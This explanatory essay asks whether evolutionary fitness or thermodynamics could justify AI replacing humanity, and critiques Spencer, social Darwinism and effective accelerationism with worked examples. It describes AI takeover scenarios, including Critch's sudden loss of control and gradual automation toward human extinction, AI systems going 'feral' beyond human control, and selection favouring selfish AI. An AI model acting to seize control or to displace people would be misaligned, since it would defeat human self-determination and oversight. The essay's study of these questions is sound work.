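# Should fitness decide whether AI replaces humanity? Evolutionary arguments for succession, and the case for human survival and choice

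## What fitness is and what AI succession would mean

AI succession is a future in which artificial agents take humanity's place, by holding control, by being the only minds left, or both. Successionism is the view that such a future would be good, or that people should welcome it. Some successionists argue from evolution. They say that if artificial agents are better than humans at surviving, spreading and gathering resources, their rise continues what natural selection has always done, and people have no good reason to resist it. Others expect the successors to be happier or wiser than humans. Opponents answer that humanity's survival matters whatever the successors' abilities, or that people are entitled to self-determination, meaning the ability to decide their own future, individually and together, without force or deception.

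The idea that machines are evolution's next stage dates from soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day dominate the world, and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that many such predictions relied on an outdated picture of natural selection as a force driving life towards ever greater perfection. Without that picture, the evolutionary case for succession has to rest on fitness itself, which biologists and philosophers have struggled to define.

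### Fitness as expected success

Herbert Spencer, a philosopher who also tried to base an ethics on evolution, coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Critics soon complained that it was empty. If the fittest are those who survive and reproduce most, the phrase means only that the survivors survive, which no observation could contradict. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in ways that invite this complaint, as when C.H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

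Most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a well-equipped animal is fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. Fitness is then the expected success of a type of agent at persisting and leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. On this definition, "survival of the fittest" means that fitter types will probably leave more descendants. In a particular case they may not, and biologists call changes in a population that come from chance "drift".

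Defining fitness as expected success matters for ethics as well as biology. Someone who calls whatever wins "the fittest", and then calls the fittest "the best", has approved every possible outcome in advance, so their standard can't guide action. Expected success is at least something people could promote or fail to promote.

"Expected" also needs careful definition, because a plain average of offspring gives wrong answers. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that has two offspring every year with one that has one offspring in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over each pair of years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three, because growth compounds. Pence and Ramsey proposed a definition in 2013 that covers such cases. They consider every line of descent an organism might have, average the logarithms of the sizes of these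 lines, weighted by probability, divide by the time elapsed, and take the limit as time goes to infinity. An organism certain to leave one offspring per generation is then fitter than one with even odds of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line is almost sure to die out eventually. An AI system that expanded quickly while running a small, repeated risk of total loss might likewise be less fit than a slower, more careful rival.

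Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to fitness. Suppose biologists expect two populations to leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but the next generation's ratio is 5 to 5. The difference may be due to chance, or the estimate may have been wrong. Counts from earlier generations cannot settle which explanation is right on their own, because chance could have affected those counts too. The biologists also need to know how one population's traits help it in its surroundings. Likewise, if machines outlived humanity after a war or an accident, their survival alone would not show that they were fitter.

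Researchers also disagree about how to measure fitness. Offspring are easy to count in animals with clear generations, but hard to count in clonal plants or in colonies where termites and fungus live as one system. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed measuring fitness by control of energy instead, and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard by a lineage's propensity to persist for a given time. The choice of measure would matter a great deal for AI. A single system that ran for a thousand years, used most of the world's electricity and never copied itself would score zero on offspring and very high on the other two measures. Anyone who wants fitter agents to spread has to say which of these quantities they want more of, a choice that biology does not settle.

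### How selection changes a population

Selection is the process by which types with higher fitness come to make up a larger share of a population. It does not depend on genes or living matter. Software can meet the three conditions for selection that Boudry and Friederich set out, following the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit them.

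A short formula gives the result for types that copy themselves from one period to the next:

p' = p × w / (mean w)

Here p is a type's current share of the population, and p' is its expected share one period later. The type's fitness, w, is the number of copies it can expect next period for each copy it has today, so growth of 10% means w = 1.10. The mean is the average of w over the whole population, weighted by each type's share. Because the formula divides by this mean, a type's share should rise only when its own w is above the average, however fast its numbers grow.

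In a simple example, two types of software agent, A and B, start with 100 copies each. A grows 10% a period and B grows 5%, with no randomness. The mean of w starts at 1.075, so in the first period A's share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1.10 / 1.075, or about 51.2%. After 50 periods of compounding, A has about 11,739 copies and B about 1,147, which gives A about 91% of the population even though B has grown more than elevenfold. If the environment had room for only 200 agents in total, the same shares would leave B with about 18 copies, so the difference in growth rates would threaten B's existence.

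Now suppose a government makes A's way of copying costly, perhaps by charging for the computing power that each new copy takes, and A's growth falls to 2%. B still ends with 1,147 copies, but A has only about 269, so B's share is about 81%. The ranking has changed only because the environment did, since both types are the same as before.

Asking which type is fitter therefore can't settle whether the government should adopt the rule. A is fitter without the rule and B is fitter with it, so the fitter type spreads either way. A defender could add a further standard, such as the total number of agents at the end (about 12,886 without the rule and 1,416 with it), but the choice would then depend on that standard rather than on fitness.

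People already create environments of this kind for other species. Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI with domestication, in which breeders choose who reproduces and may select for docility. They argue that even fierce competition among AI products can reward obedience if buyers want it. But if AI systems went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, people would lose control of the selection criteria, just as the rule that slowed type A would stop working if nobody could enforce it. The two philosophers agree that this loss of control could gravely endanger human societies.

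### Prediction, means and end

Writers on AI succession put fitness to three different uses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One use of fitness is to predict what will spread. People can make such a prediction without recommending the outcome, as they do when they forecast an epidemic. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023, as a warning, that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. Ideas can have fitness in this sense too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionist ideas might catch on and expressly leaves aside whether they are true. He focuses on how an idea can spread by explaining away a tension its holders feel.

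Fitness can also be valued as a means to other ends. What a person values will last only if those who carry it on survive, so almost everyone has some reason to care about competitive strength. The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this reasoning to humanity in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He wants to build up industries that serve people rather than machines, above all healthcare, partly so that humans gain enough collective capacity to keep pace with AI.

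The remaining use treats fitness as the end itself. This is the fitness criterion, the moral claim that an outcome is better the more it spreads fitter agents, whatever else is true of them. An agent might copy itself superbly yet feel nothing, appreciate no beauty and have no attachment to anyone. Someone who holds the fitness criterion has to count the spread of such an agent as an improvement, while someone who values fitness as a means has no reason to welcome it and may have strong reasons to fear it. Few people who talk of evolution's next step have this agent in mind, and some of them, if asked, would realize that they admire intelligence or vitality rather than fitness.

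"AI should replace us" therefore does not follow from "AI will outcompete us" without another premise. That premise might be the fitness criterion. It might also be that resistance is hopeless, which would affect what people can sensibly attempt but leave open whether the result was good.

### Control, existence and the road to either

"Taking over humanity's place" can mean two things. In succession of control, AI systems acting on their own judgement make the decisions that steer the future. Humans might still live in comfort, as wards do under a guardian. In succession of existence, humans are gone, and if anything still has experiences, it is machines. People could also move toward succession of existence without losing control, at least for a time, if they kept full authority over their machines but chose to have no more children.

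The question of who is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, matters differently for succession in control and succession in existence. A world run by unfeeling machines could still go well for the people living in it. But if those people died out, then, animals aside, there would be nobody left for whom anything could go well or badly. So a successionist about existence who cares about welfare needs a view on machine consciousness, while someone who holds the fitness criterion does not.

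Succession scenarios differ in how they unfold as well as in how they end. Critch describes two routes to human extinction. In the first, people suddenly lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities. He gave this about a 35% chance of leading to extinction, and gave a slower route a further 50%. In the slower route, companies automate one industry after another until the machine economy can sustain itself without people, and humanity then dies out through pollution, resource exhaustion, armed conflict or some mixture of these. The distinction between the routes doesn't depend on these figures, which are one researcher's forecasts from 2024. He asks readers to treat the combined 85% as a conditional forecast and to change the outcome if they can.

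A succession can be gradual without being consensual. Critch describes the slow route as effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans, and he expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate it willingly. For everyone else, it could be as forced as a sudden succession. For a succession to be voluntary, people would have to understand the choice, have a real alternative, and be free to refuse without others deciding for them.

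### The word "successionism" and the reasons behind it

Critch introduced the word "successionism" in the same essay, "for lack of a better term", and defined it more narrowly than it is often used now. He meant the view of people who expect machine species to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept that outcome. The broader definition used here also includes people who want AI systems to govern a surviving humanity. Critch thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be content with human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, but those conversations suggest that some people who build AI hold this attitude.

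People can share this attitude for different reasons. Someone arguing from fitness favours successors because they spread. Someone arguing from welfare favours them because their lives would contain more happiness or less suffering, and someone arguing from merit because they would be wiser, more creative or otherwise more excellent. These arguments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. For example, a blissful AI that competes badly would be a good successor by the standard of welfare but a poor one by the standard of fitness, and the reverse is true of an AI that copies itself tirelessly but feels nothing. An objection that defeats one argument may therefore not affect the others.

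In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes AI succession but accepts much of the welfare argument for it. She accepts that utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, implies that people should be content to let an AI replace them if it maximises value. She also agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counts only biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits.

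Philosophers would call the value she appeals to agent-relative, because it gives each agent an aim that refers to itself or its own. For example, I should look after my children, and you should look after yours. Agent-neutral value instead gives everyone the same aim, such as that there be as much happiness as possible, no matter whose. Critics of a preference for humans may call it speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight solely because of its species. Some defenders accept the label, while others reply that loyalty to one's own people need not imply that outsiders matter less in themselves.

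The same distinction applies to evolutionary arguments. If the spread of fitter agents is an agent-neutral good, the owners of type B in the example should help type A displace B. If the aim is agent-relative, and each agent should promote the survival of its own descendants, then B's owners should lobby for the rule that slows A down, provided they regard B's copies as their heirs. The agent-relative view would give humans an evolutionary reason to resist replacement, unless they came to count AI systems as their descendants.

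## Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics and its critics

Herbert Spencer thought people would soon need a new foundation for morality. As religious belief declined, moral rules that rested on divine command were losing their authority. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer offered evolution as the replacement. He published the book ahead of its place in a planned series because he feared his health would fail before he reached the subject he cared about most.

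### What "more evolved" conduct is

Spencer starts from conduct, which he defines as acts adjusted to ends. The definition excludes purposeless movements, such as those in an epileptic fit, but it covers animals as well as people. He then ranks conduct by how well it secures life. A microscopic creature that swims at random survives only by chance. A cod does a little better, though it must lay a million eggs for two young to reach spawning age. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself, cools off in rivers and brushes away flies with a branch, so it lives far longer.

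Spencer multiplies the length of a life by its "breadth", the amount of activity in it, and counts conduct as more evolved the more it increases the result. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, for example, but it does much less in any given hour. For Spencer, the most evolved conduct also secures long and full lives for offspring and for everyone else. A hawk feeds its young by killing small birds, so its conduct stays imperfect however well it hunts. Spencer concludes that conduct can become fully evolved only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another.

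Spencer's standard differs from the biologist's fitness, which counts surviving young. A pair of cod that leaves two surviving young is as fit by that count as a pair of elephants that leaves two. Spencer ranks the elephants higher because they live longer and do more. He wants parents to bring up as many young as the species needs, rather than as many as possible, and to equip each for a full life.

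Spencer gets from "more evolved" to "good" by looking at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts and a good gun carries far, so the word seems to mean well suited to an end. People praise conduct that preserves a person's own life, raises children well or helps others to live, and conduct evolves in these same respects. He concludes that "good" is our name for relatively more evolved conduct.

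Spencer then admits that his case for praising conduct that prolongs life assumes that life is worth having. Optimists and pessimists disagree about that, but he claims that both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. In support, he asks readers to imagine that cuts and bruises felt pleasant and left people better able to work, or that having one's pocket picked brought joy and brighter prospects. He thinks nobody would then condemn assault or theft, so our objection to them must come from the pain they cause.

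### Standard of good, or evidence for it?

The book contains two possible standards of good conduct, and it is not obvious which one Spencer accepts. The philosopher G. E. Moore separated them in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, he points out that Spencer claims to have shown that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. By that point, Spencer had argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Unless "better" means "more evolved", he had left out the most important step, which was to show that more evolved conduct is better.

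Moore doubts that Spencer held that view. He thinks Spencer mostly believed that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best sign of where to find it. In that case evolution is only evidence, and good evidence only if more evolved conduct is always pleasanter on the whole, which Moore thinks is extremely difficult to establish.

Spencer seems to think it enough that evolved conduct produces more life and that life is pleasant on balance. Moore shows that this isn't enough, because more life can contain less pleasure. If one policy leads to 1,000 years of life, each with a surplus of one unit of pleasure, and another leads to 200 years, each with a surplus of ten, the first produces five times as much life but half as much pleasure. Someone who values pleasure alone must choose the second. If Spencer would choose the first, he must value the quantity of life for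 its own sake, and Moore could not tell from the book whether he did.

Spencer does not treat fitness as the measure of what is good. He values life only if it brings more pleasure than pain, so he would see nothing good in the spread of a machine that felt nothing, however well it competed.

### Huxley on following nature

T. H. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known public defender, disputed the assumption that more evolved lives are happier. In his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics", he argued that pain increases as animals become more highly organised and is greatest in civilised humans. He granted that civilisation also multiplies pleasures, but said the imagination that enriches people's lives also makes them regret the past and worry about the future.

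His more famous argument is about justification. Evolution produced people's cruel impulses as well as their kind ones. Thieves and murderers, he said, "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Biology may explain how both kinds of impulse arose, but it gives no new reason to prefer one to the other.

Huxley also blamed the word "fittest", which people take to mean "best". He pointed out that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Their survival would show only that they suited the cold. He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, through laws and customs that help as many people as possible to survive.

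Huxley's contemporaries found gaps in his argument. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, published three months later, Leslie Stephen feared that humanity would lose a permanent fight against the forces that made it. That fear leaves open whether people should try anyway. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* agreed that nature is no model for conduct but complained that Huxley had not made his own ethical assumptions clear. The complaint is fair, since Huxley says much more about where moral standards don't come from than about where they do.

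Huxley exaggerated the conflict between goodness and evolutionary success. He observed that wolves can hunt in packs only if they refrain from attacking one another, and he conceded in a note that ethics is strictly a part of evolution, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. Later biology supports this. *Morality as Natural History* (Curry, 2004) describes how selection can favour care for relatives, teamwork, the exchange of favours and the peaceful settlement of disputes. So ethics is not simply opposed to nature. But the philanthropist and the thief are both part of nature, so being natural can't be what makes the philanthropist better.

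### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had identified the logical problem in the eighteenth century, when he noticed that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Purely factual premises do not entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. The step from "AI will outcompete us" to "AI should replace us" therefore needs a further premise, and so do arguments that appeal to physics instead of biology.

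An evolutionary ethicist might hope to get this premise from the meaning of the word "good". If "good" simply meant "fitter", it would be true by definition that the spread of fitter agents was good. Moore's open-question argument, from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his book, aims to rule this out. Applied to fitness, it runs as follows:

1. If "good" meant the same as "fitter", then asking "This agent is fitter, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "This agent is fitter, but is it fitter?"
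2. The question is not pointless. People who understand both words can ask it seriously and disagree about the answer.
3. Therefore "good" does not mean the same as "fitter".
4. The same test gives the same result for "pleasant", "desired" and any other natural property, meaning the kind of property that science studies.
5. Therefore nobody can define "good" in terms of natural properties.

Philosophers have argued about these steps ever since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts. Some object to step 4, because each use of the test rules out only one definition, and an untested one could still be right. Moore's defenders reply that the more definitions fail, the less likely it is that another will succeed. William Frankena objected in 1939 that step 2 assumes what Moore needs to prove, since a person who thinks "good" means "pleasant" will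 deny that the question is open.

People can also use a word competently without seeing everything its meaning contains, so a correct definition might surprise them. Defenders answer that people who accept a correct definition eventually find it obvious, and that this never happens with "good". Even people convinced that only pleasure is good still regard that as a claim about the world, not about a word.

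The most influential objection is that words with different meanings can still name the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and chemists had to discover that they name the same substance. Perhaps goodness could likewise turn out to be some natural property. Moore's defenders reply that "water" always meant something like "whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves", which left a gap for chemists to fill, and that "good" has no such gap. Philosophers have reached no consensus, and some are still repairing Moore's argument. Shackel (2021), for example, offers a reconstruction that he thinks better resists some of the standard objections.

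Even if the comparison with water is sound, it does little to show that goodness is fitness. Someone would still have to show that people were talking about fitness all along when they called things good. Yet people often condemn what spreads successfully, such as a conquering army or a profitable fraud.

### What the critics leave standing

Robin Hanson, an economist who wants people to help their own kind last into the distant future, thinks critics misuse the charge of a "naturalistic fallacy", Moore's name for the error of defining "good" in other terms. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies that the charge counts no more against evolutionary ethics than against any other concrete claim about what is valuable.

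He is right that the test applies equally to every view. "This preserves humanity, but is it good?" and "People chose this, but is it good?" are open questions too. An opponent of AI succession who uses Moore's argument against fitness can't then claim that human survival is good by definition. But showing that every view faces the same difficulty gives no reason to believe any of them.

Moore objected to defining "good", but he had firm opinions about what is good. He thought that the greatest goods were personal love and the appreciation of beauty, and that people can recognise this directly. A believer in fitness can similarly hold, as a basic commitment, that the spread of fitter agents is good, without deriving this from biology or from the meaning of a word. Neither Hume nor Moore has an argument against such a person, and Moore allowed that what is more evolved might also turn out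 to be better.

Such a person, however, can no longer say that science supports them, or that people who resist fitter successors have misunderstood evolution. They have taken a moral position, and others can examine what it implies. Moore's method was to imagine a universe that contained only the thing in question and ask whether that universe would be good. In Huxley's example, we would imagine a frozen world containing only lichens superbly adapted to the cold, and ask whether anything about it was good. Anyone who says yes because the lichens are fit should also say that the world gets better as the hardier lichens crowd out the rest. They can accept this without contradicting themselves, but few people will want to.

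### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In the same post, Hanson also argues that because each culture's morals arose through cultural evolution, it makes much less sense to claim that morals are independent of evolution. A reader replied in a comment that Hanson had confused the way people arrive at a theory with the theory itself. People also learned physics through a cultural process, the reader argued, but the laws of physics don't depend on that process.

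The comparison with physics works only if people can discover moral facts, and the philosopher Sharon Street doubts that evolution would have given them that ability. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or give us reasons to act, independently of all our attitudes.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. In almost every culture, people believe they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children before strangers and to repay kindness. Ancestors who felt the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants. The influence was indirect, because people don't inherit beliefs through their genes. Selection shaped basic inclinations, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and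 people's considered judgements grew out of those inclinations. Street suggests that if humans had evolved as social insects did, they might care intensely about the community and hardly at all about their own survival.

Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, selection has pushed our values about as wind and tides push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda, and our values could match the moral truth only by luck. According to Street, careful reflection would not fix this, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has influenced them all.

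Realists can instead say that there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better than those who did not. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Believing that one should repay kindness helped our ancestors because it led them to repay kindness, whether or not the belief was true. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface is useful in much the same way.

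Realists have defended both options. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can accept the first option if a particular moral claim is true and the second if it is false, so Darwin poses no new problem for them. Street instead gives up realism. She thinks truths about value depend on what people care about, so she need not conclude that most of our values are mistaken.

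Even if Street is right about the influence of selection, it doesn't follow that reproduction is the real purpose of our values or that we should pursue it directly. Selection has no purposes and no authority over us. Some inclinations became common because the creatures that had them left more descendants. A sailor who learns that the wind has been pushing the boat off course has no reason to make the wind's direction the new destination. As Street observes, people can also notice an inclination that evolution gave them and decide to fight it.

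Her argument creates a particular difficulty for evolutionary ethics. Her main examples of beliefs shaped by selection include the beliefs that survival is worth pursuing and that one's own offspring matter. These beliefs are part of what makes fitness attractive as a goal, and if an evolutionary origin casts doubt on a belief, it casts doubt on them. The belief that humanity should survive faces the same doubt, at least for those who think it is true regardless of what anyone cares about. People who oppose succession out of attachment to their own kind, as Nina Panickssery does, need not claim that it is true in that sense.

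### The history of social Darwinism

"Social Darwinism" is a loose name for attempts to base social policy on the struggle for existence. Spencer's case against helping the poor is the classic example. As the philosopher Neil Levy explains in *The moral consequences of Darwinism*, Spencer believed that evolution was a progressive force and that aid to the weak, the foolish and the criminal would leave later generations with more of them. He compared such aid to "maliciously providing for our descendants a multitude of enemies". Huxley attacked related ideas, using the phrase "reasoned savagery" for the philosophy of people who doubted that a community could compel its members to contribute to its upkeep.

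According to Hanson, who thinks critics have unfairly maligned the tradition, writers also applied evolutionary reasoning to colonisation, insane asylums, race laws and forced sterilisation. Many American states and Nazi Germany enacted some of these proposals in the first half of the twentieth century, forcibly sterilising people whom officials considered hereditarily unfit.

The fact that people have defended cruelty in the name of evolution does not refute the fitness criterion, since they have also defended it in the name of happiness and of God. Nor did everyone who admired evolution want conquest. Spencer thought that the best conduct was possible only once war had died out. Hanson denies that evolutionary thinking caused the Nazis' crimes, but he relies on quotations from intellectuals, which are weak evidence about the causes of a regime's actions.

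The history shows how easily people read their own preferences into the word "fit". Spencer ranked "higher" and "lower races" partly by comparing mansions with shelters made of branches, which measures wealth and technology rather than expected number of descendants. His case against aid has a similar flaw, because people who survive and raise children with their society's support are, by the biological definition, fit in that society. Spencer could call them unfit only by relying on some other standard, such as self-reliance or good character. Hanson notes that some of Spencer's opponents also defended their own policies as winning moves in the struggle for existence.

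Hanson argues that an evolutionary analysis does not obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, because aggressors risk retaliation and their victims might have made better allies. But he admits he can't guarantee that it will never recommend them. Someone who uses evolution only as a guide to achieving other goals can still follow a moral rule against killing, and so reject genocide even when the analysis favours it. If fitness is the only criterion, one can object to genocide only when it would fail to spread fitter agents.

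## Effective accelerationism's argument from physics

Some writers look for guidance in the physics of energy rather than in biology. The best known is Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who posts on X as "Beff Jezos". Forbes revealed his identity in 2023. Verdon helped to found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fortune (2023) reported that Verdon and others in e/acc argue that advancing technology, almost whatever the consequences, is the only ethical course. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he claimed to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

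### From free energy to a duty to accelerate

Writing as Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon starts from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Using it up raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how spread out energy has become. A charged battery holds free energy. After it has powered a lamp, the energy still exists, but only as a faint warmth in the room that can't do anything more. Verdon's argument runs as follows:

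1. Matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. This is dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Life is one of these forms. Copying spreads it, so evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence is a faster version of the process, because it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources.
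4. Companies and states also compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to those that help civilisation grow. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
5. People should help the whole process to speed up.
6. Intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars, so people should have no special loyalty to biological life.

The first four steps describe the world, but the fifth is about what people should do. Verdon goes from the first kind of claim to the second in one sentence, where he writes that e/acc aims both to acknowledge the process and to help it accelerate. This is the gap between "is" and "ought" that Hume noticed. One reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish younger living things. Even if the doctor were right about the ecology, the woman's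 family would still want her treated.

Verdon defends the last step by pointing out that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree. We may be glad that our ancestors did not prevent our existence, but that doesn't show that they had a reason to welcome being replaced. He also compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun circles the Earth. That belief was a mistake about astronomy, but a person can want humanity to survive without any mistaken belief about its place in the universe.

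The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, as Verdon acknowledges in a footnote. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) draws on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, according to which Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to bringing about human extinction and an artificial superintelligence. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 podcast interview, Verdon called himself "Landian" in his view of capitalism, but he hopes that humans and machines will prosper together.

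### What dissipative adaptation predicts

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about England's paper "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", explains that his result applies only to systems that meet two conditions. The system must exchange heat with surroundings at a given temperature, and an outside force must do work on it. A dish of bacteria that is kept warm and regularly shaken meets these conditions, and so does the Earth, because it receives energy from sunlight. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies it with energy.

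England builds on a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^S

Here S is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, measured in units that make it a plain number. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. When billiard balls roll to a stop, friction warms the cloth slightly. For the shot to run in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to push the balls back into motion, and S is so large that nobody will ever see this happen.

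England extends the relation to compare two states, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point. The result has four terms, each of which measures a difference between A and B:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = closeness to equilibrium + ease of reversal + average dissipation + consistency of dissipation

Dissipation is the work done by the outside force that ends up as heat in the surroundings. E/acc bases its claim on the third term, which makes a state more likely if the system dissipates more on the way there. But the first term favours states close to thermal equilibrium, and living things are far from it. The second favours states that could easily turn back into the starting point, which makes anything that takes many difficult steps to build less likely.

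Suppose A's term for average dissipation is 5 higher than B's, its term for ease of reversal is 8 lower, and the other two terms are equal. The total difference is −3, so A is about a twentieth as likely as B, even though it dissipates more. Verdon's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more free energy uses only one of the equation's four terms.

The LessWrong essay accepts England's mathematics but doubts that it predicts much about life. Sunlight that falls on a tree and its patch of soil turns into heat whether the tree is alive or dead. A living tree uses some of the energy first, but it hardly changes the total dissipation. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, and it has no life. To learn whether life could arise on another planet, a scientist would still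 have to study that planet's chemistry.

A supporter of e/acc could reply that a growing civilisation might one day capture starlight that would otherwise escape into space. It would then produce more entropy than a lifeless galaxy, and England's third term would count in its favour. That may be true, but the other terms would still apply, and nobody can calculate them for a galaxy. England's work therefore gives no grounds for confidence that the future belongs to intelligent life, whether biological or artificial.

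### Fisher's theorem and the market

Verdon's case for free markets relies on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem appears in the Beff Jezos notes as the claim that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how widely the members of a population differ in fitness. Verdon concludes that a society should keep as much variety as it can and let competition select from it.

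Fisher's theorem gives only the rate at which natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a given moment, with the environment held fixed. That rate equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from the average effects of individual genes and that parents reliably pass on. The theorem does not cover other influences that can change average fitness at the same time.

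The two types of software agent described earlier show how this works. They copy themselves exactly, so all their variation is heritable, and the theorem takes a simple form:

change in mean w = (variance of w) / (mean w)

With equal numbers of type A, which grows 10% a period, and type B, which grows 5%, the mean of w is 1.075 and its variance is 0.000625. The formula predicts that the mean will rise by about 0.0006, and it does rise, to about 1.0756. If the government then introduces its charge on copying and cuts A's growth to 2%, the mean drops at once to about 1.035. Selection still works as the theorem describes, but the change in the environment has a far larger effect.

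This matters because Verdon recommends variety as a way of coping with change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and the theorem leaves out that kind of change. Markets also differ from the theorem's populations because firms do not pass on their qualities as reliably as genes do, and one firm's success often changes the conditions for the rest. A firm's "fitness" is its ability to grow, and it may grow by making better products or by dumping its waste in a river.

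Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. After 50 periods without the charge, A makes up 91% of the agents, and the variance has fallen by about two-thirds. Keeping variety therefore requires a steady supply of new types, and Fisher's theorem does not explain where they come from. There may be good evidence that open competition encourages invention, but it has to come from studying economies.

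The physicist Stephen Hsu, who hosts Manifold, also suggested to Verdon that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible if the risk of disaster for humans were kept very low. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. His reply conflates differences between competitors with risks that they all share. If a hundred firms try a hundred designs and most of them fail, the rest carry on and others can learn from the failures. But the failure of a design that can kill everyone leaves nothing for selection to act on. A society can encourage the first kind of experiment and forbid the second, even if it sometimes struggles to tell them apart.

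### Rival measures of progress

Verdon describes the goal in several ways. He told Manifold that capturing free energy is a better measure of progress than pleasure. He also said he is trying to make civilisation last as long as possible, and called the total intelligence of civilisation "the ultimate good". In the notes, he speaks of the growth of civilisation. He thinks these aims all follow from one measure, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture.

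But they are different quantities, and they can rank two futures in opposite orders. In one future, simple machines strip planets for energy and copy themselves endlessly, with no science, art or laws. In the other, a small society of brilliant minds runs on very efficient computers. The units below are arbitrary.

| | Copying machines | Efficient minds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used per year, and so roughly entropy produced | 100 | 10 |
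| Number of copies | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| Intelligence per unit of energy | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total intelligence | 100 | 10,000 |

The copying machines produce more entropy and are more numerous, while the efficient minds are more intelligent. The machines have more "civilisation" if the word means energy capture, but they have none if it means science, art and laws. The entropy comparison depends on the period measured. If the machines lasted a thousand years and the minds a million, the minds would produce more entropy in total, despite using a tenth as much energy each year.

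If producing entropy were all that mattered, both futures would be poor choices. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares letting bacteria feed and multiply with tipping their nutrients into a black hole. Any realistic black hole formed from a star would produce more entropy from the nutrients than the bacteria would, however many times they divided. The essay likens judging a civilisation by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by how much excrement it becomes.

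Verdon would answer that intelligence, energy and survival go together in practice, since smarter creatures have often found more energy, which has helped them survive. But his company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that deliver far more intelligence per watt. If people used such chips to do the same thinking with less power, they would move down the Kardashev scale, and it would be strange to call that a decline.

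He makes a similar point himself when he criticises utilitarians. He argues that pleasure is only a rough signal that a creature is likely to survive, so anyone who tries to maximise it will end up with drugs and slot machines. The same reasoning applies to energy use, which has been a rough sign of a flourishing society. Anyone who maximised it would end up with machines that do nothing but burn fuel.

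### Why help the inevitable?

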